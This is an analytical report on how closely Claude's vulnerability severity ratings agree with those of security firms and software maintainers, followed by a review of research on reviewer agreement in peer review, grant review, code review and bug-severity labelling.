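| Claude: high | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Claude: medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Claude: low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |
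| Total | 189 | 1,222 | 402 | 55 | 1,868 |

Claude and the firm chose the same severity band for 88.0% of the findings and were within one band of each other for 97.9%. The totals imply chance agreement of 45.8%, so kappa is about 0.78. Agreement was far higher than in the CVSS survey by Wunder and colleagues, but the comparison is loose because the firms had reproduced the problems, while the survey's participants had only short descriptions.

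Linear weighted kappa is about 0.77. It is no higher than plain kappa because, although most disagreements were between neighbouring bands, 17 findings were rated at opposite ends of the scale, including 14 that Claude called critical and a firm called low. When Claude and a firm disagreed, their ratings were 1.25 bands apart on average, slightly more than the 1.18 expected by chance.

Much of the agreement comes from the "high" band. A model that rated every finding high would have matched the firms 65% of the time. Claude did much better than that, but agreement was weaker on the critical findings, which probably matter most to a maintainer with a long queue. Of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, the firms confirmed that rating for only 170 (56%) and put the other 132 in lower bands. Claude did catch most of the findings that the firms considered critical (170 of 189, or 90%).

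The firms rated a finding lower than Claude did 169 times and higher 56 times. In 132 of the 169 downgrades, Claude had rated the finding critical. Among the other findings, the firms went lower 37 times and higher 56 times. The scale explains part of this pattern, since the firms couldn't rate a finding above critical or below low. But it can't explain why Claude used "critical" 302 times and the firms only 189 times. Claude seems to have a lower threshold for "critical" than the firms do, and there is much less sign that it exaggerates severity in general.

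### Where the downgrades went

Anthropic's earlier figures make Claude's severe ratings look much worse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May 2026, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. The firms did nearly all of these assessments, and Anthropic did the rest. The reviewers judged 1,587 of the findings to be real. They rated 1,094 of those (69%) high or critical and the other 493 medium or low. In the November matrix, the same share is 96% (1,373 of 1,430).

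Claude may have got better at rating severity between May and November, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the matrix covers all discoveries from November 2025 onwards, not just recent ones. Only 57 of the findings in it dropped from high or critical to medium or low, while reviewers had already made 493 such downgrades by May. So at least 436 of those are either missing from the matrix or appear in it with different ratings.

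The most likely reason is selection, though this is an inference that Anthropic doesn't state. The matrix covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Anthropic prioritises critical and high findings when it reports to maintainers, and the ledger shows severity ratings only after a report has gone out. The matrix contains 1,868 findings, close to the 1,862 that had gone to maintainers after the firms' triage. It therefore probably describes the findings that were reported, less than a third of the 6,009 that the firms confirmed.

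Agreement can look higher than it is if findings the firm rates high are more likely to be reported to maintainers. In a hypothetical example, Claude rates 100 real findings high, and the firm rates 70 of them high and 30 medium, so they agree on 70%. If all 70 that the firm rated high go to maintainers but only three of the 30 it rated medium do, a matrix of reported findings will show agreement on 70 out of 73, or 96%, even though no rating has changed.

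The 367 findings in the matrix that both Claude and a firm rated medium are hard to reconcile with this explanation. If a medium rating from a firm kept hundreds of downgraded findings out of the matrix, it should have kept most of these out too. The numbers could still fit if Claude had rated most of the findings reviewed since May as medium or low. That would be a large change, because it had rated about 92% of the findings reviewed by May as high or critical.

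Perhaps downgraded findings were especially unlikely to be reported. Firms count a bug as real even if they expect the maintainer not to fix it, for instance because an attacker can't normally reach the affected code. Claude might rate such a bug as severe, but a firm might rate it low and then never report it. An ordinary medium-severity bug would be more likely to be reported.

Duplicates could also explain part of the gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports Garrity's count of 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings among the ledger's 7,349 entries. If the downgraded findings included many duplicates, and the matrix leaves duplicates out, some downgrades would be missing from it even though no one had revised a rating. Firms can also revise their ratings later, but it would be surprising if they had raised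 hundreds of them again. A list of all confirmed findings with both ratings, including the unreported ones, would show which explanation is right.

Anthropic had published an even earlier comparison in April. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that contractors had matched Claude's severity rating exactly on 89% of 198 manually reviewed reports and had come within one band on 98%. They added that if these results held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high ones. The results apparently didn't hold in the May update, where exact agreement on the real findings can't have been above 69%, because every drop from high or critical to medium or low is a mismatch.

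Selection also hides cases where Claude rated a flaw too low. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 findings by May, according to Help Net Security, and at most about 150 of those came from the nearly 17,000 that Claude rated medium or low. A dangerous flaw that Claude rated low would probably not have been reviewed by then. The November matrix has only 34 findings that Claude rated low, and the firms raised seven of them, three to critical. This sample is too small, and its selection too unclear, to show how often Claude underrates a flaw, but it is a reason not to treat Claude's low ratings as safe to ignore.

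### Whether the firms saw Claude's rating first

The agreement figures mean more if the firms chose their ratings without knowing Claude's, but Anthropic's descriptions of the process don't say whether they did. The May update says that reviewers "re-assess" severity, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors "agreed with" Claude's assessment. Both phrases could describe reviewers who saw Claude's rating first, or a comparison Anthropic made after the firms had rated the flaws independently.

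This matters because seeing a number or label tends to pull a person's own judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. The 493 downgrades in May show that reviewers were willing to overrule Claude, but its ratings could still have influenced them. A reviewer hesitating between medium and high may choose high because she has seen that rating in the report. The firm's rating would then partly reflect Claude's, and a kappa of 0.78 would overstate how well two independent assessors agree.

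Anthropic could, with little extra work, test whether Claude's ratings influence the firms' ratings by hiding Claude's rating on a random half of the findings it sends them. If agreement was about the same in both halves, anchoring would be a minor concern. If agreement was much lower where the rating was hidden, the ratings firms gave after seeing Claude's would partly reflect Claude's own judgment, which would make them a less independent standard for scoring it.

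### What maintainers make of the same findings

Maintainers, unlike the firms, have to do the repairs, and they know how people use their software and what it is supposed to protect against. The dashboard's agreement matrix leaves out maintainers' ratings, but outside analysts have compared those ratings with Claude's.

The software supply company Echo examined 27 of the early findings that had received CVE identifiers. As Help Net Security reports, Mythos Preview had rated eight of them critical, 15 high and four medium. Maintainers and independent CVSS scorers rated one critical, 16 high, eight medium and two low. They disagreed with the model on 14 of the 27, and in 13 of those cases the model's rating was higher. They agreed with only one of its eight critical ratings. Exact agreement was therefore 48%, compared with 88% in the November matrix. The sample is small, but 88% is still outside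 the 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 66%.

One of the downgrades concerned Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks called workflows. Mythos Preview described an attacker taking control of other users' workflows and rated the flaw critical. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3, which is low, because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could then affect only workflows they knew about. If the maintainers are right, the model's description of the damage was incomplete rather than false. A model reading source code could plausibly notice that one user's request can reach another user's data but miss that hardly anyone could send that request.

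Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings on a later version of the ledger. Among findings with both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. These are totals for each assessor, so they don't show how often the two agreed on individual findings. But even if Claude had rated every finding that the maintainers considered high or critical the same way, the maintainers would have given those ratings to only 56% of the findings that Claude did. Garrity doesn't report how many findings the comparison covers.

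The four comparisons give very different answers to the same question. "At most" marks the figures calculated from totals:

| Source of the comparison | Who gave the second rating | Share of Claude's high and critical ratings that stayed high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Mostly outside firms, real findings only | 69% |
| Echo, 27 CVEs | Maintainers and independent scorers | At most 74% |
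| Garrity, ledger | Maintainers | At most 56% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Outside firms, findings on the ledger | 96% |

The 96% and 56% figures come from different groups of findings, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure how far firms and maintainers disagree. Maintainers' ratings also come mostly from published advisories, and some maintainers fix a bug without publishing one. If they are more likely to do this with bugs they consider minor, the available ratings would make maintainers' judgments look closer to Claude's than they are.

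Maintainers may also reject a finding altogether. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, he judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. Some of the 19 may have been mistakes by the model. But a bug can be real without being a vulnerability if the project never promised to protect users from that kind of attack. A firm that reproduces such a bug can count it as a true positive while the maintainer says there is no vulnerability, even if they agree about everything the program does. Confirming such a flaw therefore requires some of the same judgement as rating its severity.

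### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific severity rules, which maintainers often have and Claude can't see when it rates a finding. One maintainer may therefore call a flaw critical when another would call it low. Anthropic adds that the firms take this context into account, "which is why their assessments tend to be lower".

The MinIO and Temporal cases fit the first half of this well, since in both the lower rating depended on who already holds a powerful credential. The second half is less convincing, because if the firms had fully taken each project's rules into account, their ratings should be close to the maintainers'. For MinIO, the firm's rating fell between Claude's and the maintainer's, as one would expect from a reviewer who knew more than the model but less than the people who run the project. One case can't show this is typical. Comparing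 firms' and maintainers' ratings of the same findings would be more informative, and the ledger is designed to hold both.

Garrity suspects a simpler cause, that Claude makes a generic judgement because nobody with expertise in severity wrote it a careful prompt. That would be easy to fix, but missing project rules would be harder because someone has to write them down for each project, and some maintainers may never have done so. Without the answers behind each rating, it is hard to tell how much either cause contributes.

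A newer Anthropic service may offer a way to test why the ratings differ. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes OSS Scanner, which sends findings to maintainers without human review. Anthropic acknowledges that the reports can overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong, and it lets maintainers supply guidance on how to rate severity. If missing rules are the main problem, that guidance should bring Claude's ratings closer to the maintainers'. If the ratings barely change, the cause is more likely to be how the model weighs the information it has.

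Anthropic had penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses, check 97 high and critical findings from an early version of the scanner. They judged one invalid. Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and the remaining 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure. These results suggest that most of the flaws were real, but they don't show how many deserved their high or critical rating.

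### Deferring to the maintainer

When the ratings differ, Anthropic will "generally defer to the maintainer's assessment", according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. This policy determines whose rating to use when a report needs a deadline, but it doesn't establish that the maintainer is right. Maintainers know their software best, but they also have a reputation to protect and limited time for repairs.

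Severity ratings will soon affect how long Anthropic waits before making a vulnerability public. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that, for findings reported from 1 January 2027, the wait will be 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise, unless a patch comes out sooner. The previous policy set 90 days regardless of severity, so the gap Garrity found between Claude's ratings and the maintainers' can't have come from maintainers trying to get a later deadline. From 2027, a maintainer who lowers a flaw's rating from high to medium will gain 15 days. The incentive is probably small, since maintainers who are making progress can ask for a 14-day extension anyway, but future comparisons will have to allow for it.

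Some specialists don't think severity should affect the disclosure deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities, has argued that a flaw's severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Anthropic's policy reflects a different but compatible concern, presumably that a serious flaw does more damage for every day it stays open.

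Anthropic generally defers to maintainers, but if it has credible evidence that attackers are already exploiting a flaw, it aims to disclose the flaw within seven days, regardless of the maintainer's rating.

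## What low agreement among peer reviewers does and does not show

Anthropic's records of severity ratings go back only to November 2025, but researchers have been measuring agreement between scientific reviewers since the 1960s. Like a maintainer reading a bug report, a reviewer has to find what is wrong and then decide how much it matters. Reviewers of the same paper often reach opposite verdicts. They can do so even when they agree about every flaw they both noticed, so opposite verdicts don't by themselves show that scientists disagree about how serious a flaw is.

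### How often reviewers agree

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, so about a third of the variation in reviewers' scores came from differences between the manuscripts. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.17 in the studies that used it. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, and giving them more weight lowers the average intraclass correlation to 0.23.

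Low agreement may partly reflect the statistic used to measure it. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* examined a German journal whose reviewers mostly recommended revision, and argued that Cohen's kappa makes reviewers look less reliable than they are. The reviewers agreed substantially about acceptance but not about rejection, where one would expect a serious flaw to have the most effect.

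NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice tested whether a second committee would make the same decisions as the first. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test in 2014 as programme chairs and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test from 2021. Each time, the chairs picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent them to two independent committees.

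| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Kappa, from these counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. The 2021 figures slightly overstate agreement, because the 580 papers in the "neither" row include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the initial reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of decisions and kappa is 0.31.

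Many of the split decisions were close calls. The area chairs, who recommend a decision after reading the reviews, could mark a paper as one that might reasonably move up or down. If these cases count as agreement, the share of split decisions in 2021 falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. The committees agreed less about which papers were best. One chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

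A study of grant proposals seemed to show no agreement among reviewers. Elizabeth Pier, Molly Carnes and their colleagues recreated US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review panels, in which 43 reviewers gave 83 ratings to 25 real proposals. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) gives the estimated reliability as zero, with a 95% confidence interval that reached 0.14.

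Erosheva and her co-authors warn against treating that zero as proof that grant review is arbitrary. The NIH had funded all 25 proposals, so they came from roughly the top 18% of submissions, and reliability falls when proposals are similar in quality. Using data covering the full range of proposals at two organisations, they estimated reliabilities above 0.6. It matters whether such a figure describes one reviewer or an average of several, because three reviewers with an individual reliability of 0.33 produce an average score with a reliability of 0.6.

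Reviewers seem to agree more about bad proposals than good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding 81–82% of the time for the weaker proposals and 33–35% of the time for the best ones. More expertise didn't improve agreement. Ratings of flaws may follow the same pattern. If so, and if a strong AI system rarely makes disastrous mistakes, its judges will mostly see flaws of middling severity, and their agreement will look poor even if all of them would recognise a disaster.

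### What reviewers share with their own committee

Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a NeurIPS score is a matter of opinion. They split each score into the paper's quality as all its reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general strictness, and a remainder. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After they removed strictness, about half of the variance left was specific to one reviewer, and they describe this half as subjective.

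Calling the remainder "subjective" goes beyond what the model can support. The remainder includes real differences of opinion, but also flaws that a reviewer missed, passages she misread and changes of mood. To separate her settled opinion from her inconsistency, researchers would have to ask her to score the same paper again, as Wunder and colleagues did with vulnerabilities.

The model may also overestimate how much of the variation in scores is shared between reviewers on different committees. If half the variation in a single score is shared, two individual reviewers' scores should correlate at 0.50, but averages of three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75, because averaging partly cancels out differences between reviewers. The committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29 between individual reviewers, close to the 0.34 that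 Bornmann and colleagues found, although Cortes and Lawrence treat the 0.55 as consistent with 0.50.

A possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influence one another, and something like this happened in the recreated NIH panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels, apparently because each panel had settled on its own standard.

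Members of these panels spent part of their meetings discussing what the scores meant, and panels that did this more converged more. With only four panels, that correlation is weak evidence. But the result is a reason for caution about severity ratings that a team has agreed on together, like those at the Eclipse Foundation, because a second team might agree just as firmly on a different rating. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two committees reached unanimous but opposite decisions on 24 papers.

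### Missed, disputed or weighted differently

Suppose four reviewers read a trial of a blood pressure drug, and the researchers excluded patients who dropped out from the analysis. Ann notices this, thinks it ruins the result and recommends rejection. Ben doesn't notice. Carla notices but thinks excluding those patients was correct because they never took the drug. Dev agrees with Ann that it is a flaw but considers it minor because so few patients dropped out. Ben, Carla and Dev all recommend acceptance.

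An agreement statistic counts Ann's disagreements with Ben, Carla and Dev the same way. But Ben missed the flaw, and might agree with Ann once someone shows it to him. Carla disputes that it is a flaw, and a statistician might be able to settle that. Only Dev accepts that it is a flaw and disagrees with Ann about how serious it is.

Two reviewers with exactly the same views on severity could easily write very different reviews, because each may miss flaws that the other finds. In the 2008 study mentioned earlier, human reviewers found 27% of the errors that researchers had planted in medical manuscripts. If two such reviewers search independently and every error is equally easy to spot, both will find about 7% of the errors, and at least one will find 47%. Their lists will share about a sixth of the errors that either one reports. Some errors are easier to spot than others, so the real overlap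 is probably larger.

In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Some reviewers may have seen the same issue and judged it too minor to flag, so these figures mix problems that reviewers missed with problems they disputed or weighed differently.

After the decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and their seniors the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. They got answers about 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48% of the responses, the respondent considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7% the respondent thought the other committee had been right. In comments, respondents described cases where one committee had found a wrong proof, a methodological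 flaw or close earlier work that the other had missed. They also described disputes about how serious a paper's limitations were, but the researchers grouped these with disputes about the value of the contribution and gave no count for either.

The experiment provides a small but direct test of what happens when both committees know about a flaw. The conference would accept a paper that either committee recommended unless the other had found a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. Four papers that one committee had accepted were rejected for this reason. For two more, the committees disagreed about whether the flaw was fatal, and the conference accepted the papers on conditions the committees set jointly. A possibly fatal flaw reportedly determined the outcome in only six of the 203 split decisions, and the committees remained divided over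 its severity in only two of those. Most of the other splits were probably about how good or interesting the paper was, or about several lesser weaknesses together.

Pier and colleagues came closer to studying severity by comparing the number of weaknesses each reviewer listed with the score that reviewer gave. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports their conclusion that each reviewer was consistent in turning weaknesses into scores, but that the way of doing so varied between reviewers. This seems like what one would expect if reviewers weigh flaws differently.

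But a count treats every weakness as equal. If one reviewer lists three typos and another lists three invalid experiments, they should give different scores. To compare their standards, the researchers would need cases where both reviewers named the same weakness. The claim about consistency also rests on only about two ratings per reviewer (83 ratings from 43 reviewers).

The study of AI reviewers by Kim and colleagues gets around much of this, because they handed scientists individual criticisms to rate. Nobody could miss a criticism that was already on the page. If the raters' 60% agreement on significance covers only criticisms that both of them accepted, the study's agreement rates and kappas imply that 100 criticisms written by human reviewers would divide roughly as follows:

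| Two raters' judgements | Criticisms |
|---|---|
| Both accept it and agree on its significance | 50 |
| Both accept it but differ on its significance | 33 |
| They disagree about whether it is correct | 15 |
| Both reject it | 2 |

On these figures, scientists disagreed about how much an accepted criticism mattered roughly twice as often as they disagreed about whether a criticism was correct. This is much better evidence of disagreement over severity than any split between conference committees. Some of the 33 may still come from raters who would have answered differently on another day.

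Disagreement also persists when the flaws are narrower and easier to check. In the study by Bianchi and colleagues, the AI checker and the human examiners differed over which confirmed mistakes were substantive.

AI reviewers may change how much disagreement comes from missing flaws and how much comes from weighing the same flaws differently. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the planted errors in the preprint that Interia reported. Two independent searches with that success rate would share about 92% of the errors that either found. Planted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones, so these figures may be too high for ordinary papers. But if such tools work nearly as well on ordinary papers, reviewers who use them will start from almost the same list of flaws, and more of their disagreement will be about whether those flaws are real and how much they matter.

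### Turning separate scores into one verdict

Reviewers may agree on every strength and weakness of a paper and still disagree about whether to accept it. In *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* (2015), the philosopher Carole Lee points out that reviewers judge different qualities, such as novelty and soundness, and then have to combine them into one overall score, a process sociologists call commensuration. The NIH tells its reviewers to weigh the criteria as they see fit, so two reviewers can both follow the instructions and still give different overall scores.

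Researchers now often use "commensuration bias" to mean differences in how reviewers weight criteria. Lee was more interested in weights that work against the aims of science, even if every reviewer shares them. She cites an analysis of 32,546 NIH applications in which a one-point change in the score for approach, which covers methods, was associated with a 6.7-point change in the overall score, compared with only 1.4 points for innovation. She notes that these units are odd, because overall scores supposedly ran from 1 to 9, but the first change is still nearly five times the second. If the NIH wants to fund groundbreaking work, its reviewers may share weights that give innovation too little influence.

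Lee also suggested that social bias could enter at this step, with reviewers weighing the same strengths and weaknesses differently for different applicants. *NIH peer review* (Erosheva, Grant and colleagues, 2020) examined the gap between the preliminary scores of Black and white applicants and found that scores on the separate criteria completely accounted for the gap in overall scores. The gap therefore arose before reviewers combined the criteria, and correcting the weights would not have removed it.

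Some journals avoid part of the problem by asking reviewers for fewer judgements. Lee gives the example of PLOS ONE, which asks reviewers whether a study is technically sound and leaves its importance to readers. Reviewers there don't have to weigh soundness against novelty, but they still have to decide how serious a technical flaw must be to make a study unsound.

### Learning one set of weights from many reviewers

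In 2013, the AI conference AAAI tried to write down how much weight reviewers should give each criterion. Its organisers preferred exciting but imperfect papers to safe ones, so they told reviewers to recommend strong acceptance for any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one of eight criteria and did not score 1 on any. Many reviewers ignored this rule, under which a very clearly written paper would earn a strong acceptance even if it was below average in every other way.

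Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, proposed learning the rule from the reviews instead. Each review scores a paper on several criteria and gives an overall recommendation. Their method looks for the single function from criterion scores to recommendations that best fits what all the reviewers recommended. The only constraint on the function is that a paper scoring at least as well as another on every criterion must get at least as good a recommendation. The function's output then replaces each reviewer's own recommendation.

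"As close as possible" could mean several things. In this invented example, five reviewers agree on the criterion scores of two papers but not on their overall value, and all scores are out of 10:

| | Soundness | Novelty | Overall recommendations | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 3 | 9 | 8, 7, 7, 3, 2 | 5.4 | 7 |
| Paper B | 8 | 4 | 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6.2 | 6 |

Paper A is original but has a serious flaw, while Paper B is sound and a little dull. Three of the five reviewers prefer Paper A, but the other two strongly dislike it. Fitting a function to their recommendations by minimising the squared gaps gives the mean, which puts Paper B ahead. Minimising the absolute gaps gives the median, which puts Paper A ahead. So even with the same opinions, "what the community thinks" depends on the technical choice of how to measure the gaps.

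Noothigattu and colleagues chose between such options by setting three conditions. If all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the function should return that recommendation. If two papers' recommendations are each sorted from best to worst, and the first paper's are at least as good at every position, the function should not rank the first paper lower. Finally, no reviewer should be able to pull the result towards her own opinion by exaggerating. The mean fails this last condition, because a reviewer who lowers Paper A from 2 to 1 brings its mean down to 5.2, while the median stays at 7. Within the large family of formulas they considered, only the sum of absolute gaps meets all three conditions.

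The learned function makes the most difference when a paper happens to get unrepresentative reviewers. If Paper A goes only to the reviewers who gave it 7, 3 and 2, its average is 4, and the conference will probably reject it. Under the learned function, each of those reviews counts as a 7.

The researchers tried the method on 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference. The papers it selected overlapped by 79.2% with those the conference had accepted, so about a fifth of the list would have changed. When NeurIPS used a second committee, about half the list would have changed. The comparison is loose because the conferences and methods differ, but it suggests that uneven weights explain only part of the disagreement between reviewers. The overlap also can't show whether the new list was better, because nobody has a list of the papers that deserved acceptance.

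AAAI used the method in 2022. *No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) challenges several of the method's assumptions and describes a trade-off between meeting some of the original conditions and reflecting what most reviewers agree on.

A more modest use is to find reviews that deserve a second look. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) measures a review's commensuration bias as the distance between its overall score and the learned function's score for the same criterion scores. In the example, the reviewer who gave Paper A a 2 has a bias of 5, and the reviewer who gave it an 8 has a bias of 1. Programme chairs have used large values to tell area chairs which reviews to watch. A large value may not reflect bias, since the reviewer may have noticed something that the criteria don't cover.

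The average distance over all reviews also indicates how much evaluators differ in their weights. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) applied the idea to people who judged the quality of reviews rather than papers, and found an average gap of about 0.46 points. Fitting a separate function to each type of evaluator did not reduce the gap, so at least in that study, the differences were between individuals rather than between groups with distinct standards.

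Learned weights can settle how much soundness should count against novelty, but the method takes the criterion scores as given, so it can't settle how much a particular flaw should lower the soundness score. If Ben misses the flaw in the drug trial, he will give the trial a high score for soundness, and the learned function will turn that into a favourable recommendation. Ann and Dev both accept the flaw, but she may give the trial 3 for soundness while he gives it 7, and the function will carry their disagreement about severity into its recommendations.

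### Whether reviewers should agree

Some disagreement between reviewers is useful. Lee argues in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* that people who treat low reliability as damning overlook legitimate disagreement about how to interpret and apply a field's standards. *Registered report protocol*, the published plan for a study of grant reviewers, argues that no reviewer knows a whole field, so an editor may want reviewers with different expertise.

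Differences between reviewers are most clearly useful for catching flaws. A second, independent reviewer will usually find some that the first overlooked, and the editor can combine the two lists without deciding which reviewer was right. An editor who chose reviewers for their agreement might lose this benefit, because people who think alike are likely to miss the same flaws.

Variety in how reviewers weigh flaws can also help a field. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for those mistakes to vary, since consistent ones could shut out the same kind of paper every time. When reviewers vary, a researcher whose unusual work is rejected by one committee can try another. This is a reason to have many judges, but it doesn't help determine how serious the flaw in a given paper is.

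It is also unclear how much of the disagreement is useful. If it came mainly from differences in expertise or background, those differences should help predict which reviewers will disagree. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, tested this with 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. They looked at how similar the reviewers were, their experience and expertise, the research area and how deeply they had reviewed the application. Several of these factors were associated with agreement, but most of the effects were small. Disagreement may therefore also come from personal standards that no record of a reviewer's background captures, or from ordinary inconsistency, which has none of the benefits Lee describes.

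## Disputes over severity in code review and bug reports

On most large software projects, programmers read one another's changes before adding them to the shared code. This practice, called code review, resembles peer review, except that the author can often fix a problem and resubmit the same day. A reviewer who comments on a change decides whether it contains a defect and whether the defect is severe enough to keep the change out until someone fixes it.

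Gerrit, a popular review tool, partly separates objecting to a change from blocking it. Reviewers can object with a score of −1, which doesn't block the change, or −2, which does. A +1 expresses support, and a +2 approves the change. Only a project's core members can give +2 or −2, so other reviewers can't use a score to mark a defect as serious enough to block the change.

### Changes that split their reviewers

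In *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2020), Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues studied 49,694 changes that had more than one reviewer, from two projects in OpenStack, a cloud computing platform, and two in Qt, a toolkit for building applications. Depending on the project, between 15% and 37% of the changes received both a positive and a negative score on the same version. Only 466 changes, just under 1%, received both a +2 and a −2.

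Many of the milder splits turned out not to be disagreements. The researchers read a sample of 630 changes from the projects Nova and QtBase that had received both +1 and −1 but nothing stronger, and found no real dispute in 407 of them (65%). Typically, the reviewer who gave −1 had raised a problem that the reviewer who gave +1 had missed, like Ben in the drug trial example.

Nearly all the clashes between +2 and −2 were real, but they were often about something other than a flaw in the code. When the author abandoned the change, the objection was external to the code in 54% of cases in Nova and 61% in QtBase. Usually someone had already fixed the problem elsewhere, or the change didn't fit the release plan. In Nova, senior members also gave "procedural" −2 scores, regardless of the code's quality, to keep any unplanned change out while the team stabilised a release.

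Most changes with split scores were eventually merged, including an average of 71% of those whose positive and negative scores were equally strong. In Nova, 61% of the changes merged after a clash between +2 and −2 were merged without a revision to address the objection, mostly because the right point in the release schedule had arrived. In QtBase, 36% were, usually because someone had persuaded the objector to withdraw the score.

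The order of the scores seemed to matter. When the approval came after the block, between 75% and 94% of changes were merged, compared with 43% to 58% when the block came second. Hirao and colleagues suggest that a late supporter can get a blocked change merged. But in Nova, scheduling was the issue in 30 of the roughly 49 changes merged after a late approval, so in many cases the approval may have come because the scheduling issue had passed.

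One Qt review comes closer to a dispute over severity. The first reviewer approved the change, but the second blocked it because it didn't cover enough. They argued about this for five days and never agreed. A month later the author, who had not joined the discussion, abandoned the change and never submitted another to that project. Objections to a change's design, the most common internal reason for abandoning one, may include disputes like this, but the researchers didn't count them separately.

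The scores could also miss disagreements. Reviewers can see each other's scores, and some follow a custom called lazy consensus, which means staying out of the discussion once somebody has objected. A reviewer who considers the objection trivial may therefore never say so.

### One bug, several severity labels

Duplicate bug reports allow a more direct test, because several people have rated the same flaw. In the bug tracker Bugzilla, whoever reports a bug also picks its severity, from "trivial" up to "blocker". People often report the same bug separately, and developers later mark the reports as duplicates. Tian, Ali and colleagues (2015), in *On the unreliability of bug severity data*, checked whether duplicates had the same severity label. They also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, weighted by the size of the gap between labels.

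| Project | Duplicate reports | Reports in groups with conflicting labels | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOffice | 422 | 28.9% | 0.538 |
| Mozilla | 1,471 | 36.6% | 0.675 |
| Eclipse | 4,965 | 50.8% | 0.595 |

The figure for all three projects together is 46%. The abstract gives about 51%, which is the result for Eclipse alone. Even 46% overstates how often two reporters disagree, because if one label in a group of three reports differs, all three are counted as conflicting.

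OpenOffice had the fewest conflicts but also the lowest alpha. Its conflicting ratings may have been further apart, or chance agreement may have been higher. Alpha in all three projects was below 0.8, the level Krippendorff recommends for data that researchers rely on.

Tian and colleagues left out every report labelled "normal", because that is the default label and some reporters leave it in place without thinking. This was sensible, but it removed nearly four-fifths of the duplicate reports, including real disagreements in which one person considered a bug normal and another considered it critical. The results therefore describe only people who picked another label, and it is hard to say whether including deliberate "normal" ratings would raise or lower agreement.

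Developers sometimes mark reports as duplicates when one describes only part of the problem in the other, so different severity labels could both be right. To see how common this was, the researchers read 1,394 reports in 437 groups with conflicting labels. In 95% of the groups, the reports described the same problem. At least one person had reported the same Eclipse bug twice with different severities.

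Duplicate reports describe the same flaw, but the reporters' circumstances may differ. If a spreadsheet program crashes while sorting a column, someone who loses an afternoon's work may call the bug critical, while someone who had just saved the file may call it minor. Both may be accurately describing how the bug affected them. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single correct label, but less so for developers, who can read all the reports. Of 21 developers who answered a survey by Tian and colleagues, nine said they consider all the labels when duplicates conflict.

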